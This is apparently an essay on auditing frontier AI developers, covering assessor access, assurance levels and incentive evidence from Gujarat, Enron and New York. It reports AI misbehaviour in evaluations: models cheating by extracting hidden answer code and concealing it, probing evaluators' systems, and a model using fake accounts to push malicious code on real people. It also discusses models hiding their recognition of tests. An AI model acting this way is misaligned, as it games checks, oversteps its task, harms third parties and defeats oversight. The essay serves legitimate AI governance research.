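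The proposals also leave out the part of aviation and drug law that would be easiest to copy, the rule that an aircraft manufacturer or drug company must satisfy the regulator before it can sell its product. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release its model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Congress could require developers to complete a specified set of outside tests before release without treating a pass as proof of safety. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are already expected to do something close to this.

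## What an outside assessor can find out

An auditor and a tester could examine the same AI model and learn quite different things. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, promises that a filter will block requests for help with biological weapons, that its staff will test the filter before every release, and that its safety officer will approve the results. An auditor can establish that the staff ran the test on 3 May and the officer approved the results on 5 May, while a tester can find that some dangerous requests still get through.

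The auditor might not notice that the staff's test was too easy. The tester would not learn that the chief executive had pressured the officer to sign, or that Alder's engineers use a stronger, unfiltered model internally.

### How a correct finding can mislead

Readers may also take a correct finding about one part of a company as a verdict on the whole. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an "abstraction error". Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. The paper describes four ways the error can happen:

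- The assessor examines the company's best-known model and never sees a riskier one, such as an internal research version.
- The company changes the settings around the model after the assessment. A new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even if the model stays the same.
- The parts are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it works through a long task with many tools.
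- The company protects its public service well but its stored model files badly. A thief who copied the files could run the model without any of the safeguards that the assessor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study the whole company, including its models, governance and computing hardware. Hardware matters because records of its use can reveal a large training run the company has not disclosed.

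### What each kind of access supports

| Access | What the assessor can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the methods tried get dangerous help from the product | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | How much the model could help someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Reasoning records | Whether the model wrote that it was cheating or suspected a test | Anything the model did not write down |
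| Weights and internal signals | Whether the model holds information that it does not mention | Whether that information affects what it does |
| Internal documents | Whether the company recorded the steps it promised | Whether the records match what people did |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | What staff do not know or will not tell |

Testing a model through its public interface can be unreliable. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes switch to a weaker model when their computers are overloaded, without telling evaluators, so a tester may measure something weaker than the model customers normally use. They also report that companies update models in the middle of a test.

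Interviews can reveal problems that documents such as signed certificates don't show, including pressure from management. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing employees had certified parts of the aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

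Most assessors get far less access than the table lists. At the end of 2025, according to the same paper, most had only the access an ordinary user has, and those who tested models before launch rarely got them more than a few weeks ahead. Few saw records of the model's reasoning, and those who did usually saw only a handful of examples.

Companies can also refuse access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs developers' consent to test models before release. In September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of a model's pre-release testing for the first time. AISI later tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

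### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level requires more time and access than the one below it.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off some filters. It also reads some internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The team can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps in the company's paperwork. But it takes the company's word for most things, so it would miss abilities that take skill to draw out and anything the company hid. The paper's sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system "can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

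AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and roughly matches what accountants call reasonable assurance. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, removes all the safeguards and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use. It also compares written policies with release checklists and with accounts from staff in several departments. This can reveal negligence and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are typical and that the company is not deceiving it.

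An audit at AAL-3, or high assurance, lasts for years. Auditors get full access to every model, follow major decisions as the company makes them, and can look into anything that worries them. Someone other than the company pays them. They should be able to detect most concealment, including a large secret training run, but could still be fooled if someone tampered with the monitoring.

AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for situations in which the audited party might cheat at every opportunity, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check computer chips for tampering and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. The audited party should be able to evade detection only by methods that the audit's designers had never thought of.

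The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

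A $1 million audit would be 0.05% of Alder's $2 billion annual revenue, so price is a poor reason for a company of its size to stop at AAL-1. A shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason to stop there.

The Illinois audit is hard to place on this scale because its auditors can read internal records, much as at AAL-2, but need not test the model, which even AAL-1 auditors do. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and that could gain from demand for deeper audits. The scale is still useful because it spells out what an auditor at each level would miss.

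### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not publish how long the work took.

METR mainly measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

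| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside test therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures.

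OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment and told METR about them, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but it makes a drop in incidents hard to interpret, since a model could be behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better. METR thinks no ordinary pre-release test can distinguish the two.

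AISI, like METR, has reported cheating in its tests. In one cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI uses a monitor to count cheating attempts, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

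METR has also assessed developers' written arguments, which is closer to an audit. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report in which Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it thought Anthropic's tests might have missed problems because the model recognised that it was being tested. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

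A second review, in May, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Most of its tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's updated review. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

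A compliance auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had carried out the survey would have found little wrong, apart perhaps from the miscounted answer. METR was also free to ask whether 16 answers were enough to support the claim.

In both reviews, METR based some of its confidence on people having already used Opus 4.6 without serious trouble. Nobody has that evidence before a release, so an assessor who must report before launch should usually be less confident.

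### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 had a much more alarming result. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time, and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

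In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

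Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even if the model thought that nothing was real. They are right, since in July the model acted on that belief when the people involved were real.

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the same situation because of better training or because the models recognised the test. An auditor who checks once a year is unlikely to settle this if the two organisations with the best access cannot.

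The incident also led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests. It could resume most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. A law that required outside tests before every release would need a plan for such a pause.

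### Why a clean test is weak evidence

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, with a test that detects 60% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The test catches 12 of the dangerous models and passes the other 8, along with all 80 safe models. Every model that fails is dangerous, but so are 8 of the 88 that pass. A pass therefore roughly halves the probability that a model is dangerous, from 20% to about 9%, but leaves it far from zero.

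How often testers find flaws depends heavily on their time and skill. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting past a model's safety rules. The UK government reported that the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, but that every system tested could still be bypassed. A team with one hour would probably have found a universal jailbreak in the older model but not in the newer one. A report of no jailbreaks therefore means little unless it includes how long the testers had, what access they had and how skilled they were.

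Some dangers also arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final models could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

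### Models that recognise a test

A test is supposed to predict how a model will behave in use, which is harder if the model can tell when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement of it by Apollo Research and the MATS research programme, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Leading models were already good at identifying which transcripts came from tests.

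Access to a model's internal signals gives an assessor a different kind of evidence. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the signals inside Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The classifiers could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use, so the signals contained information about which kind of prompt the model had received, whether or not its output mentioned this. The result does not prove that the model used that information.

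IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank briefing, cites more recent figures from AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An assessor who relied on the model to mention the test would have missed most of the cases in which it recognized one.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

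The 96% figure shows that AISI could almost never observe this model without the model suspecting a test. It does not show a rise from the 80% for Opus 4.6, because considering that something might be a test is different from concluding that it is. It also does not show that the model is good at recognising tests, since it might suspect them during ordinary work too. And a model may notice a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway.

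Models may also respond differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and changed the apparent user. The study covered 280 identities, four tasks and 24 models, according to *Models Notice Who Is Asking* in the newsletter highlearningrate (2026). This can matter in ordinary work because some coding tools show the model the user's email address.

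When the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could report less confidence about their own behaviour, be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and reason more often. The effects were small on average and differed between models and individuals, so an assessor cannot correct for them with a single adjustment. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but this is "no longer visible" in newer ones. Assessors could at least repeat some tests under ordinary identities and compare the results.

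All this mostly makes good results weaker evidence of safety. In the example of 100 models, suppose some dangerous models behave well because they recognise the test, and the detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. Now 14 dangerous models pass along with the 80 safe ones, so about 15% of the models that pass are dangerous. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models are likely to be better at concealing that they recognise a test.

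But awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it would be in normal use. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them when it would otherwise have held back. The Mythos 5 investigation gives reason not to rely on that excuse.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that assessors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt replied that reviewing random real conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Assessors probably need to review real conversations, which can show whether test results carry over to ordinary use, and also to run tests, which can cover harmful situations before they arise in public use.

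### How long a result stays valid

An audit finding about the past does not go out of date. If Alder skipped a promised test in June 2028, that will still be true in 2030. But a conclusion about how safe Alder's products are now can become misleading "within days or weeks", according to Brundage and colleagues, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

Developers release new models much more often than yearly audits take place. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of four OpenAI releases between 27 February and 19 November 2025, about one every three months. Anthropic had Mythos 5 by June 2026, Mythos 5.1 by September and Mythos 5.2 in November. An auditor who tested Mythos 5 in July and reported the following January would have described a model two versions out of date.

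Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes:

- Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year is enough.
- A new training run, release or serious incident should prompt its own review.
- The behaviour of a model in daily use needs continuous automated monitoring.

By this measure, Illinois's yearly audit is suited to checking whether a company has a working approval process, but not whether its newest model is dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice is better for checking the latter because it calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market.

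The paper also suggests that every certificate should name the model version and settings it covers, and should lapse or drop to a lower level if these change materially. That would stop a company from advertising an old result for a new product. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. A developer may adjust a model's instructions every week, usually with no effect on safety. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but AI assessors have not yet agreed on any. Until they do, the assessor should specify in advance which changes will count, because a developer with a certificate to protect has a reason to call every change minor.

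## Do auditors paid by the audited company tell the truth?

Even an auditor with excellent access may write a misleading report to win next year's contract. Most AI audit rules let the developer choose and pay its auditor. The first audits under the Illinois act are not due until 2028, so nobody knows yet how auditors of frontier developers will behave. But companies in other fields have hired their own auditors for decades, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India, where economists measured how often auditors' reports were false and then changed who hired and paid the auditors.

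### The pollution audits of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to pay for a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the rules, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

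The plant audits were unreliable. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about $800. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they placed 233 of these plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

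1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

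Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect a re-check. The table compares rounded figures for the two groups at that point.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
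| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29% | 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors under the old rules appear to have been making up readings for airborne particles. They placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Some of this continued under the new rules, where auditors placed 39% of plants just below the limit and the re-checks found 14%.

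Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing firms' incentives, not just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of it, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations. It usually threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities if they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but it rarely made such threats over small violations.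 More truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected the regulator to act on them.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors received only higher fees, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If they faced only re-checks, a reputation for leniency would still help them get hired.

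Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price. But re-checks at the plants had not started by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the study. The experiment's results may not hold for Gujarat's current system, because it lacks the re-checks that made false reporting risky. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but did not adopt them.

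### Which changes could work for AI?

The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to audit, perhaps 5 to 15 developers, and at first would have only a few qualified auditors.

Random assignment could still work. Suppose there are eight developers and five qualified audit firms, two of which have advised Alder, the hypothetical developer. A regulator would pick Alder's auditor at random from the other three. Alder might guess which firm was coming, but it could not dismiss the firm over a harsh report or renew its contract in return for a favorable one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business. That applies to frontier developers, so a term of about three years seems sensible.

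Paying from a central pool would be the easiest change to copy. If each of the eight developers paid in $1 million, the pool could fund eight audits at roughly the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second assurance level. Setting the fee would be harder than in Gujarat, where auditors took similar measurements at every plant. A regulator could base the fee on how many models a developer has and how much access the audit requires. If the fee did not cover the work, auditors would be tempted to skip some of it, as they probably did in Gujarat.

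A 20% sample of eight audits is only one or two a year, so it would be better to re-check a few findings from every audit. A second team could confirm that a safety test took place on the stated date, or run the test again. Either check would require the auditor to keep proper notes, which Illinois lets developers restrict, and the developer to keep the version of the model that the auditor examined. Re-checks also work poorly for matters of judgement, such as whether a safety officer has enough power.

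The accuracy bonus would be the hardest to copy because it requires a known right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for creating one, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For example, a regulator could have a signed approval removed from a developer's records and check whether the auditor notices. But the regulator would probably need the developer's help, and the developer could warn an auditor it liked.

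### What accounting changed after Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. When one of Andersen's technical experts objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for Enron.

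Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Andersen as a whole had much more to lose from a scandal than it earned from Enron, but Enron was a huge client for the Houston partners who handled the account. The risk to a firm's reputation may not restrain the people who do a particular audit if their careers depend on keeping the client.

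Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed several things about how public companies' auditors work:

- A new oversight board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. It inspects the largest firms every year.
- Auditors may not sell their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial computer systems.
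- The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, though the firm can stay.
- A committee of directors who are independent of management hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.

The audited company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

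Credit ratings provide further evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Credit rating is a concentrated market with well-known firms, so it may be a closer parallel to AI auditing than Gujarat is.

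Andersen's collapse also left only four large accounting firms, which makes it risky for a regulator to close another. The problem would be worse in AI. If a state had three qualified auditors and barred one, some developers might be unable to get an audit. A regulator could more credibly threaten smaller penalties, such as fining the firm, barring the individuals responsible or making the firm pay for a repeat audit.

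### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

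Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found audit reports from 18 and notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether they rely on a tool enough for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell an employer with no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

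The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it, so even an honest audit may do the public little good. Wright and colleagues suggest that a lawyer might advise against publishing because a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination, while the city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

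The tools did worse in a larger set of audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits by 11 auditors and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. So auditors did report unwelcome results, and some employers published them.

The audits were often poor, though. Some tested a tool on invented applicants with randomly generated scores, and 83% of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some real or test applicants. One auditor graded tools against several standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed a tool, even though some of its audits lacked this information for the vast majority of applicants. Nearly all the employers and vendors with audits from both 2023 and 2024 used the same auditor for both. Both patterns could be innocent, since clients may keep an auditor because it is good and may not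 publish the audits their tools fail. But without re-checks like those in Gujarat, the public cannot tell whether that is the case.

The auditors disagreed about what independence meant. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked under the law. Some auditors also advised their clients on how to fix problems, while others thought auditors should never do this. Some employers had used another of their own departments for early audits. One auditor said it would be very easy to choose data that gave "stellar results", but that they would not do it.

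The city did little to catch bad audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

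According to the comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

Agencies that receive frontier AI audits could easily end up in the same position. The Illinois attorney general may have nobody on staff who can tell a careful audit from a careless one.

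### How the AI laws compare

| Safeguard | Where others have used it | What the AI laws and proposals do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | Gujarat | The European Commission assigns the assessor for some AI systems. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses |
| The fee does not depend on the result | Gujarat | Illinois and California's SB 813 require this, but the company still pays |
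| Auditors do not check their own work | US accounting | California's AB 1405 requires this. Illinois bans only financial interests, without defining them |
| The audit changes hands | US accounting (lead partner), Gujarat (firm) | Illinois sets no limit. The EU's platform law limits a firm to ten years |
| Someone inspects or repeats the auditor's work | US accounting, the Gujarat experiment | The Illinois act does not provide for this |
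| The regulator gets the report directly | Gujarat | The FRONTIER Act requires this. In Illinois, the developer sends a redacted copy |

The ban on fees that depend on the result is useful but easy to get around. An Illinois developer's auditor knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is unfavorable, so the developer does not need to offer a bonus for a favorable one.

Rotating auditors is also less effective than it appears. Gujarat's old rules made plants change audit firms after three years, yet auditors still falsely reported nearly a third of readings as compliant. A lenient firm that had to leave one plant could offer the same leniency to another. Rotation probably helps more when a regulator chooses the replacement.

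Illinois could improve its audits most cheaply by hiring a second team to re-check a few findings from each one. Developers could keep choosing their auditors while the market is small. But legislators would have to give the second team access to the full report and the evidence behind it.

### Should the company pay?

There is a good case for making AI companies pay for their audits. The companies create the risk and can afford the cost, and taxpayers should not have to subsidise them. Regulators may also lack the money or knowledge to run audits themselves. Gujarat's board had too few staff to regulate its roughly 20,000 plants, and New York City's department missed most of the potential problems in the audits it did read.

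Defenders of the usual system also argue that reputation keeps auditors honest. This is more plausible for AI than for pollution, because a few well-known firms would do most of the audits and each would lose a lot if it approved a dangerous model. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to do good work, and they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

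Reputation also deters bad audits only if people find out about them. False accounts often come to light when a company runs out of money. Most dangerous AI models will probably not cause a catastrophe soon after release, so a careless audit of catastrophic risk may have no visible consequences for years, and the auditor could keep its good reputation during that time.

Another argument for letting companies choose their auditors is that an auditor who returns every year knows where to look. One of the New York auditors told Groves and colleagues that working closely with clients on their data made better audits possible. A regulator could keep this benefit by assigning an auditor for several years.

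These arguments support having the company pay for the audit much more than they support letting it choose the auditor. In Gujarat, plants now pay for auditors they do not choose. Software makes the choice, and J-PAL points out that this leaves regulators no say either. Such a system would also address a developer's fear that hostile officials might pick a hostile auditor.

There are several other ways to pay for or choose an auditor:

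- **Independent directors choose.** This is how American public companies hire their accountants. It would be cheap and quick to introduce, but the directors still answer to the company's shareholders.
- **The government pays or does the testing.** This removes the commercial pressure, but depends on public budgets, skilled staff and, where the law gives no right of access, the developer's consent.
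- **An insurer hires the auditor.** After Enron, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that companies insure their accounts against errors and let the insurer choose the auditor. An insurer wants to know the truth because it pays for mistakes. But no policy is likely to cover the full cost of an AI catastrophe, so the insurer would care only about losses up to its limit.
- **Developers pay into a pool, and a regulator assigns the auditors.** Anthropic's June framework raises both ideas. This is closest to what worked in Gujarat.

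The pool seems the best choice for frontier AI, because the companies are few and can easily afford it. It should pay for re-checks as well as audits. Gujarat had not started its re-checks by 2019, perhaps partly because it lacked money or staff. A levy on developers would make re-checks less dependent on an agency's yearly budget.

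## Who can hold an auditor liable

The threat of a lawsuit can keep an auditor careful, but only if someone has the right to sue. The developer that hired the auditor might sue, as might people who lost money by relying on the report and people whom the model physically harmed. Until the Illinois audits begin, older cases about accountants and product certifiers are the best guides to how courts would treat AI auditors.

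Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone attack the computers that run factories. In March 2028, its staff skip the test for one model. Alder's hypothetical auditor, Cedar, plans to read the test results for every release. For this release, a Cedar employee finds the test plan but no results, and marks the item complete anyway. In November, Cedar reports that Alder has substantially complied and that Cedar examined the results for every release.

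In December a bank reads the report on Alder's website and lends Alder $50 million. In February 2029 an attacker uses the model to disable a safety valve at a chemical plant, and the explosion injures a worker. Alder loses its customers and goes bankrupt, and the bank loses its money.

### The developer that hired the auditor

Alder has the simplest claim because it has a contract with Cedar. Auditors owe their clients the "care and caution proper to their calling", as Cardozo (1931) wrote for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. Cedar did not carry out its own audit plan, so Alder could probably show that Cedar was careless.

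However, Alder's own staff skipped the test. Cedar would argue that Alder caused its own loss, and a court might reduce the damages or reject the claim. Alder would have a better case if the staff had hidden the missing test from senior managers, who had hired Cedar partly to find such omissions.

The contract may also limit what Alder can recover. Audit firms often negotiate a cap on what they owe a client, sometimes as low as the fee. Neither the Illinois act nor California's AB 1405 forbids such a cap. If Cedar charged $1 million and capped its liability at that amount, an honest mistake would require it to repay Alder no more than its fee.

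### People who relied on the report and lost money

The bank has no contract with Cedar, and American courts have long hesitated to let such people sue an auditor for negligence.

*Ultramares* is the classic case. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified that a New York rubber importer was worth over $1 million when it was insolvent. One of the importer's employees had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and a check against the importer's other books would have exposed them. The auditors supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. A company that relied on one copy to make loans lost money and sued, and a jury awarded it $187,576.

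Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit negligent, but set the award aside. He reasoned that if auditors owed a duty of care to everyone who might read their work, a single mistake could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which public weighers had certified the weight of a load of beans and given the buyer a copy of the certificate. The weighers were liable for their mistake because the certificate's purpose was to inform that buyer.

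California adopted a slightly more generous rule after the collapse of Osborne Computer. Its auditor, Arthur Young, approved accounts that showed a 1982 profit of $69,000. According to the investors' expert, the company had lost more than $3 million, and the audit had over 40 deficiencies. A senior auditor had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended telling Osborne's board about weaknesses in its accounting controls, but his superiors did not. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence.

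The state's supreme court rejected that basis for the award. It held in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (Lucas, 1992) that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Others can sue over a negligent misstatement if they meet the test in section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. The test requires that the auditor intend its report to guide a person or limited group in a particular kind of transaction, or know that its client intends this. For example, an auditor who knows that the client will use the report to obtain a $50,000 loan can be liable to the lender, even without knowing the lender's name, but an auditor who does a routine yearly audit for no stated purpose generally can't be held liable to a lender.

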